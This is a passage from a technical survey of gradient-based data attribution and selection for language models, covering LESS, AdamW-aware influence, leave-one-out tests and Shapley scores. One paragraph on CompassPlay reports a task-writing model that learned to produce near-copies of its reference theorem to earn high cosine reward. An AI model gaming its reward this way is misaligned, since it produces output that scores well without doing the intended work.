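The original experiments compare complete methods, so they don't show how much of the result comes from the gradients. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) separates how examples are represented from how they are selected. It compares LESS gradients with hidden states and with vectors from a separate text-embedding model, using cosine similarity for all three. The main model is Llama-2-7B, and the targets are BBH, TydiQA, programming problems, school mathematics (GSM8K) and a harder version of MMLU.

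In one experiment, they sorted the candidates into ten groups by distance from the target examples and trained a separate model on 500 examples from each group. With LESS gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance. With the other two representations, the relation was weak or inconsistent. This experiment is better evidence for the scores than a comparison of the top group with random data, because it also tests the order in the rest of the ranking. However, results for groups of 500 can hide many errors in the scores of individual examples.

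Lower loss did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Distance in LESS gradients predicted accuracy well on four of the five tasks, but the closest group by text embedding gave higher accuracy than the closest group by LESS on four of the five, despite a much higher loss on the target examples. Xia and colleagues had noticed the same mismatch between loss and accuracy in their runs. The derivation of gradient scores concerns only the loss, so a method can predict the loss correctly and still choose data that gives lower accuracy.

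Nayak and colleagues varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000, with three seeds each, and LESS reached the lowest loss on every task. It had the highest accuracy on three of the five tasks, while hidden states did best on school mathematics. Random data often caught up at the larger sizes. When they selected from a different instruction pool, Dolci Instruct, the representations that take less compute matched or beat LESS on accuracy. They used cosine similarity for every representation and did not vary the optimizer correction, so these results bear on gradient similarity as a whole, not on its individual corrections.

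The rule for selecting data from the scores also affects the results. LESS ranks each candidate by its highest score on any target, so candidates that match one target can fill much of the selection. Nayak and colleagues found that this rule did poorly on three of their five tasks. A round-robin rule, which goes through the target examples in turn and selects the most similar remaining candidate for each, tended to do best with small selections.

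Dai and colleagues met the same problem when they asked LESS to serve several abilities at once. They selected data for Llama-3-8B from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning problems, to improve seven benchmarks in coding, mathematics, logic, knowledge and following instructions. Their alternative, BIDS, standardizes the same influence scores as described earlier, then adds one training example at a time, choosing whichever most exceeds the average of the current selection on some target. The table gives average accuracy across the seven benchmarks:

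| Share of data | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

LESS fell behind random data at 10% and 15%, although it stayed 0.4 to 0.8 points ahead on a base model from another family. Many of the examples it selected had their highest scores on MMLU, yet accuracy on MMLU did not improve. BIDS used the same scores differently and gained 0.7 to 1.6 points over LESS. This roughly matches or exceeds what Xia and colleagues gained from the Adam correction, so a selected dataset can perform poorly because of the selection rule even when the scores are sound.

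### Selecting during pretraining

Fan and colleagues tested the optimizer correction more directly by changing the scoring formula while keeping the training optimizer fixed. They trained language models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on filtered web text. At each step, the method scores twice as many sequences as it needs, then trains on half of them, favoring those with high scores.

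The score is the dot product of a sequence's rescaled gradient and the average gradient of 4,096 sequences from five question-answering benchmarks, minus a penalty for resembling sequences already in the batch. Every sequence has 512 tokens, so the dot products don't have the length bias that LESS had to correct.

When the model was trained with AdamW, scores that used AdamW's rescaling selected the best data, and selecting with Sophia's or Lion's formula hardly improved on training without selection. When Muon was the training optimizer, AdamW's rescaling and even plain gradients selected better data than Muon's formula. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences between formulas may not be reliable.

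Fan and colleagues offer an explanation based on the spread of the scores. If the scores predict the fall in loss and follow a normal distribution, keeping the better half improves the average by about 0.80 standard deviations, so more spread should mean a larger gain. They prove that AdamW's formula gives more spread than plain gradients, but only under a condition on the size of the second moments. For two equally weighted parameters with second moments of 9 and 0.81, AdamW's formula instead gives about 0.67 times the variance of plain gradients. Multiplying every score by ten also increases the spread tenfold without changing the ranking, so a wider spread alone does not show that one formula ranks examples better than another.

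When each optimizer used its own formula, selection lowered the loss on the benchmarks by these amounts:

| Optimizer | 124M model | 720M model |
|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 0.018 | −0.004 |
| Muon | −0.015 | 0.049 |

AdamW and AdEMAMix, which share a scoring formula, benefited most. These figures compare models trained on equal amounts of text, but the selection method had to compute gradients for twice as much text to choose its training data. The scores identified better sequences than chance, but when Fan and colleagues let standard training use as many tokens as the selection method processed, standard training had lower loss and higher accuracy with all five optimizers.

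Matlin and colleagues call for this kind of accounting in their position paper. They propose comparing attribution with selection methods that need less compute, giving each the same total budget and counting the compute used for scoring. Computing the gradients for LESS took 48 hours on a single A100 GPU, though the stored gradients can be reused for new targets. Matlin and colleagues also argue that attribution should lead to general rules about useful data, which developers could apply to a new corpus without computing gradients again.

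### When the score is a reward

*CompassPlay* (2026) also compares cosine and dot product, in reinforcement learning. A single seven-billion-parameter model writes programming tasks and learns to solve them. It is rewarded for writing tasks whose gradients align with those of a set of reference mathematics problems. Over the last quarter of training, accuracy averaged 58.31% on coding and 48.13% on mathematics with the cosine reward, compared with 55.99% and 45.16% with the dot product.

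The dot product was ahead on mathematics until about step 160 of 200, and each reward was tested in only one run. Both runs estimated gradients from the rewards of sampled attempts, while the main method uses loss gradients on correct solutions. Across three runs of the main method, the standard deviation was 0.18 points for coding and 2.87 for mathematics. If the runs in this comparison varied similarly, the coding gain would be much larger than the variation between runs, but the mathematics gain would not.

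Gradient length also matters differently here than in LESS, which ranks a fixed pool. A model that writes its own tasks can learn to produce long gradients if the reward favors them. Using the cosine removes this incentive but not others. In a related experiment on theorem proving, the task writer could see its reference theorem, and after 75 iterations under the cosine reward, 96% of its eligible tasks were near-copies of that theorem. These copies scored well because their gradients were very similar to the original's, but the solver had already proved the original.

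### Removing documents or suppressing tokens

Selection can also keep harmful data out of training. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used an influence-function method instead of projected gradients to trace toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33% but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 21%.

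Scores for individual tokens worked far better. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries, which removed influence from common function words, and looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens. Penalizing about 2% of the tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to one billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. Tokens chosen with the 160-million-parameter model also worked for the larger models. Among these studies, this is the strongest retraining evidence that the choice of tokens matters. However, the successful version also changed the query and replaced deletion with a penalty, so token-level scoring alone does not account for its advantage.

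## Comparisons with the measured effect of removing training examples

Selecting or suppressing data changes thousands of examples at once, so errors in individual scores can average out. A stricter test removes a single example from training and compares the resulting change in a query's loss with the change the attribution method predicted. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models trained with AdamW in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* On two language models, a formula that follows AdamW's updates had rank correlations about twice those of a formula that assumes plain SGD. For fact tracing, however, dividing by $\sqrt V$ added almost nothing once $R$ was in use.

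### Removing one example from one step

For a training example $z$ in the batch at step $t^*$ and a query $z_q$, the test works as follows:

1. Train for $T$ steps, record every batch, and measure the query's loss under the final parameters $\theta_T$.
2. Return to step $t^*$ and repeat its update without $z$.
3. Run the remaining steps with the same batches in the same order, which gives slightly different final parameters $\theta'_T$.
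4. Measure the query's loss again and subtract the first value:

$$\Delta(z,z_q)=L(z_q,\theta'_T)-L(z_q,\theta_T).$$

A positive difference means that training on $z$ lowered the query's loss. Deng and colleagues repeat this for a random sample of training examples and compute the Spearman correlation between the measured and predicted differences. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings of the examples are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

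Replaying the same batches keeps random variation between training runs from hiding the effect of one example. It also narrows what is measured, because the replay removes only one use of the example. If training goes through the data three times, the other two uses remain.

The SGD formula in the comparison is more elaborate than a dot product. Under SGD, leaving out $z$ shifts the parameters by $\eta_{t^*}\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*})$. At every later step, the same batch has a slightly different gradient at the shifted parameters, which multiplies the shift by $I-\eta_tH_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss. The predicted difference is therefore

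$$\Delta(z,z_q)\approx\eta_{t^*}\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_tH_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_{t^*}).$$

Dropping the product and taking both gradients at the same checkpoint leaves the TracIn term.

### Following a removal through AdamW

Under AdamW, leaving out an example changes the parameters and the two moment averages, and those averages affect later steps. AdamW-influence, a formula from Deng and colleagues, tracks the changes in all three. A dot denotes the rate of change as one gradually removes example $z$ from the batch, $g_z$ is the example's contribution to the batch gradient $g_t$, and all products are taken parameter by parameter.

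At step $t^*$, the removal changes the averages by

$$\dot m=-(1-\beta_1)\,g_z,\qquad \dot v=-2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,g_z.$$

The factor 2 comes from differentiating the squared gradient. After bias correction, these changes alter the parameters by

$$\dot\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\dot\theta_t-\eta_t\left(\frac{\dot{\hat m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}-\frac{\hat m_t\,\dot{\hat v}_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)^2}\right),$$

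where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $\dot\theta$ is zero before the removal. The first term in the large brackets is the change in momentum, and the second is the change in the divisor.

At each later step, the shifted parameters change the batch gradient by $u_t=H_t\dot\theta_t$, and this feeds back into both averages:

$$\dot m_t=(1-\beta_1)\,u_t+\beta_1\,\dot m_{t-1},\qquad \dot v_t=2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,u_t+\beta_2\,\dot v_{t-1}.$$

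Repeating the last two calculations up to step $T$ gives $\dot\theta_T$, and its dot product with the query's gradient is the predicted difference in loss. In practice, one backward pass over the recorded steps handles all examples together, and sums of outer products of per-example gradients replace the Hessians. This takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD version.

Dividing the example's gradient by a fixed $\sqrt V$ keeps only the momentum term. It leaves out the example's effect on the divisor and all later effects through $H_t$. Suppose a parameter's batch gradient is 1 at every step, so $m=v=1$ and each step moves the parameter by $\eta$. One example contributes 0.1 to the gradient at a single step. With a fixed $V$, removing this example would reduce the parameter's total movement by $0.1\eta$, because momentum only spreads the effect over several steps.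 But removing it also lowers the second moment by about 0.0002, which lengthens the following steps by about 0.01%. This lengthening fades by only 0.1% per step, so it adds up to about $0.1\eta$ of extra movement, and in the long run the two effects cancel.

Real gradients change sign from batch to batch, which keeps the momentum well below $\sqrt v$, so the change in the divisor matters less. But the divisor reacts much faster at the start of a run. At step 20, bias correction gives the latest squared gradient a weight of about 5% instead of 0.1%.

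### Rank correlations on language models

Deng and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text from WikiText-2 and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. In each setting, they removed 50 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the loss on 256 held-out passages or dialogue summaries. The step counts below follow from the batch sizes.

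| Model and training data | Steps | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 128 tokens | 48 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 128 tokens | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens | 96 | 0.00001 | 0.785 | 0.393 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens | 96 | 0.0001 | 0.327 | 0.158 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 examples | 64 | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |
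| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 examples | 64 | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 examples | 64 | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |

The AdamW formula gives the highest correlation in every row, and in most rows its lead is far larger than the standard deviations across five runs. However, the training settings matter about as much as the formula. The SGD formula at the lowest Llama learning rate does about as well as the AdamW formula at the middle one. The Llama runs were also shorter than their 100-step warm-up, so the learning rate never exceeded about two thirds of the values in the table. The highest Llama correlation therefore comes from training that barely changed the model.

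Both formulas assume that the effect of a removal is linear, and the error from this assumption builds up. Deng and colleagues estimate that, up to constant factors, step $t$ adds the following error to parameter $i$, where $u_t$ is again the change in the batch gradient:

$$\frac{\eta_t\,u_{t,i}^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}+\frac{\eta_t\,\|\dot\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}.$$

The error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps, and it is largest for parameters with small second moments, where Adam's division amplifies it. On small image classifiers, the estimated error had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, so it could flag unreliable scores without retraining. For batches used near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within each batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

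### The reverse check

Perhaps the AdamW formula does better simply because dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ shrinks outliers, which could help whatever the optimizer. To test this, Deng and colleagues also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with SGD and applied both formulas:

| Classifier and learning rate | Trained with AdamW: AdamW formula | Trained with AdamW: SGD formula | Trained with SGD: AdamW formula | Trained with SGD: SGD formula |
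|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 | 0.047 | 0.707 |
| Fully connected, 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.968 |
| Convolutional, 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.808 |
| Convolutional, 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 | 0.461 | 0.613 |

The formula that matches the optimizer wins each time. If rescaling helped only by shrinking outliers, the SGD formula should not beat it so clearly on SGD-trained models. This is the best evidence that fidelity to the optimizer matters in its own right, although it comes only from small classifiers. (The higher correlations under SGD don't mean that SGD-trained models are easier to explain. At the same learning rate, an SGD step usually moves the parameters much less than an AdamW step.)

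The removal test compares the whole ranking of training examples with a measured effect, while data selection only requires useful examples near the top. This difference may explain why the result appears to conflict with the pretraining experiments of Fan and colleagues, in which AdamW's formula selected better data even for a model trained with Muon.

### Selection with a short look-ahead

Deng and colleagues also used the formulas to choose training data. At each step, the method draws a batch of candidates and estimates how much training on each would lower the validation loss $K$ steps after the current update. It then trains on the candidates with the largest estimated reductions. A larger $K$ includes more of an example's later effects but accumulates more linearization error. For a digit classifier, the best of four tested values of $K$ rose from 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 to 10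 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001, as the error analysis predicts.

The language-model experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu 3, an instruction dataset, with TydiQA as the target and $K=2$. The offline methods in the table score the data after a complete training run and then retrain on the selected examples. The values are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Method | All parameters, half the data | All parameters, 80% | LoRA, half the data | LoRA, 80% |
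|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| AdamW formula, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| SGD formula, during training | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW formula, during training | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Matching the optimizer improved selection during training in all four cases, but for LoRA with 80% of the data the difference is only about one standard deviation. The comparison does not include a random-selection baseline, so it ranks the methods without showing that any of them beats chance. None of the methods scales gradients to unit length.

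### Contributions to a single step

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap, with a correlation of about 0.11 for SGD-based scores and above 0.99 for its own. However, the two figures seem to come from different comparisons, and neither measures how removing training examples changes the finished model.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint payoff among players. Each player gets the average gain from adding them to a group of the others, taken over all possible groups. In-Run Data Shapley treats the examples in a batch as the players and the change in validation loss after one training step as the payoff. An example's total value is the sum over the steps that used it. Under SGD, the examples' contributions are additive to first order, so each example's value at each step is its TracIn term and can be computed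 without trying every group.

Adam breaks this additivity because the divisor depends on the whole batch. Ding and colleagues restore it by holding the optimizer's state fixed and giving each example the Adam step it would cause alone, much like the update vector $\Gamma$ in LESS. To compute the scores quickly, they then simplify this step until it is linear in the example's gradient:

$$\phi_z\approx-\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta_t)\cdot\frac{c_1\,m_{t-1}+c_2\,g_z}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\epsilon},$$

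where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are Adam's averaging weights after bias correction. The part with $g_z$ is the one-sided score with a fixed $V$. The shared momentum part doesn't change the order of examples within a step, but it does enter an example's total. Even an example with a gradient of zero would get credit or blame for momentum that earlier batches built up.

The correlation above 0.99 was measured against the change in loss after an explicit Adam step. This confirms that a first-order expansion predicts the effect of one small step well, but it doesn't measure how the effect develops over the rest of training. In the same Adam run, SGD-based scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured change in loss (the paper's introduction gives 0.74). The figure of 0.11 appears to come from comparing scores from two separate runs, one with SGD and one with Adam. Such runs produce different models,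 and the same example can affect them differently, so a low correlation doesn't mean that the SGD formula fails on a given Adam run.

Ding and colleagues also estimated Shapley values by retraining on random subsets of the data. The correlation between the values under SGD and those under Adam was only 0.06. They don't report how well two sets of estimates agree for the same optimizer, so part of the disagreement could be sampling noise.

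The simplified score ranks examples at a single step in nearly the same order as the unsimplified Adam formula, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.75 in a separate test on the first ten steps of training, when the second-moment average changes fastest. Computing the simplified score while training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 slowed training by about 5%.

The practical tests are harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of examples from a sentiment dataset and retrained. With Adam for both scoring and training, accuracy was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% after removing random examples. With SGD for both, accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 81.3%. Their Adam-based method gained 1.8 points over random removal, while the SGD version gained 2.6. No run used SGD scores to prune data for a model trained with Adam.

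In a retrieval test on about 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the source of a paraphrased query ranked 6.6 on average with Adam-based scores and 150 with SGD-based ones. This gap is far larger than the gain from $V$ in the fact-tracing ablations. Neither score normalizes gradient length, so Adam's rescaling may have provided some of the benefit that came from unit normalization in those ablations.

### Effects that appear after the first step

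How well a one-step score predicts the effect of removing an example depends on how AdamW carries the change through later updates. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, replaced the gradient of one whole batch with that of another, continued the original and modified runs on the same later batches, and recorded the difference in loss at each step. They predicted this difference by tracking the change through the parameters and both of AdamW's moment estimates, as AdamW-influence does.

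When each part of the state was perturbed separately in simple systems with quadratic losses, a change in the parameters had its largest effect on the loss after about 6 steps, a change in the first moment after about 16, and a change in the second moment after about 26.

On two small image classifiers, they then ranked the replaced batches by the size of their largest effect on the loss over 12 steps, whether it raised or lowered the loss. Predictions from the full formula had rank correlations of 0.888 and 0.762 with this ranking. The measured effect after one step had correlations of only 0.545 and 0.566, so even a perfect one-step score would have missed much of what followed. Because the ranking ignores the direction of the effect, these correlations are not comparable with those of Deng and colleagues.

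Liu and Li also tested Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters on three text collections. Median rank correlations over eight steps ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, and the predictions had the correct sign for the largest effect in 65 of 72 cases. For these models, they estimated the response numerically from small perturbations instead of computing the full formula. The experiment supports the assumption that effects are nearly linear over a few steps, but it does not compare AdamW's formula with SGD's.

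On the image classifiers, they chose replacements with equal effects after one step and continued training with 32 different sequences of later batches. The replacements' later effects ranked similarly across sequences, with median rank correlations of 0.955 and 0.872 between a single sequence's ranking and the average ranking. Delayed effects are thus partly predictable before the later batches are known, which is encouraging for methods that give each example a single score.

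### What carries over to projected cosine scores

TrackStar differs from these methods in almost every setting that the removal tests vary. It uses one checkpoint, holds $V$ fixed and scales gradients to unit length. Random projection also prevents use of the full AdamW formula, because the formula requires a separate second moment for every gradient entry. Deng and colleagues therefore use random masks, as does the dattri-LLM library.

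Liu and colleagues, who built dattri-LLM, included TrackStar in a removal test on GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B, training each model for only 16 steps. They took TrackStar and MAGIC, which backpropagates through the whole training run, from the Bergson library. On GPT-2, AdamW-influence had a rank correlation of 0.845, close to MAGIC's 0.833. On two of the three models, for every Bergson run that finished, a dattri-LLM method was at least as accurate and at least as fast. Those methods were AdamW-influence and EK-FAC, an influence-function method with a more detailed curvature estimate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer correction. The test is also not independent of the first study, because the two papers share three authors.

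Retraining-based benchmarks don't yet provide the missing evidence on normalization. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) avoids leave-one-out tests for language models because even approximate versions need hundreds of retrained models. It instead measures how useful attribution methods are for data selection, toxic-example filtering and fact tracing. It tests cosine similarity on all of these tasks, but tests the plain dot product only on filtering and fact tracing, where the score is computed directly from the ranking. The data selection tasks, which train a model on the selected data, therefore offer no comparison between normalized and unnormalized gradients.

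The removal tests of Deng and colleagues don't compare normalized with unnormalized gradients, since both of their formulas keep the gradient's norm, which a cosine would discard. The GPT-2 experiments also use text blocks of equal length, so they lack the variation in length that is one of the main reasons for normalizing on C4.

Several differences help explain why matching the optimizer matters so much more here than in the fact-tracing ablations. A measured loss difference depends directly on how the optimizer used the example, whereas a label marking a sentence as stating a fact is the same for every optimizer. The fact-tracing ablations also added $V$ to scores that were already normalized, and normalization had already removed some of the outliers $V$ could have corrected. Besides rescaling, the AdamW formula adds momentum, a changing divisor and feedback from later steps, and Deng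 and colleagues don't test an SGD formula with only a fixed $\sqrt V$ added. Their gains are therefore an upper estimate of fixed rescaling's possible contribution only if the other parts don't work against it.

Modeling an Adam step requires dividing only the training example's gradient, while TrackStar divides both the training and query gradients. The removal results therefore support LESS's reasoning for dividing only the training gradient more directly than they support TrackStar's use of $V$ as a curvature estimate.

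A high correlation over 50 random examples also doesn't guarantee good retrieval from a corpus, because it mostly reflects the order of ordinary examples, while a search of C4 depends on the top ten among 365 million. The language-model runs in these tests lasted at most 96 steps, compared with 187,000 for the model trained on C4. A score at the final checkpoint is closest to the short-horizon case in which the AdamW formula did best, so it is better suited to predicting the effect of one more training step than to recovering the effect of a document the model saw long before.
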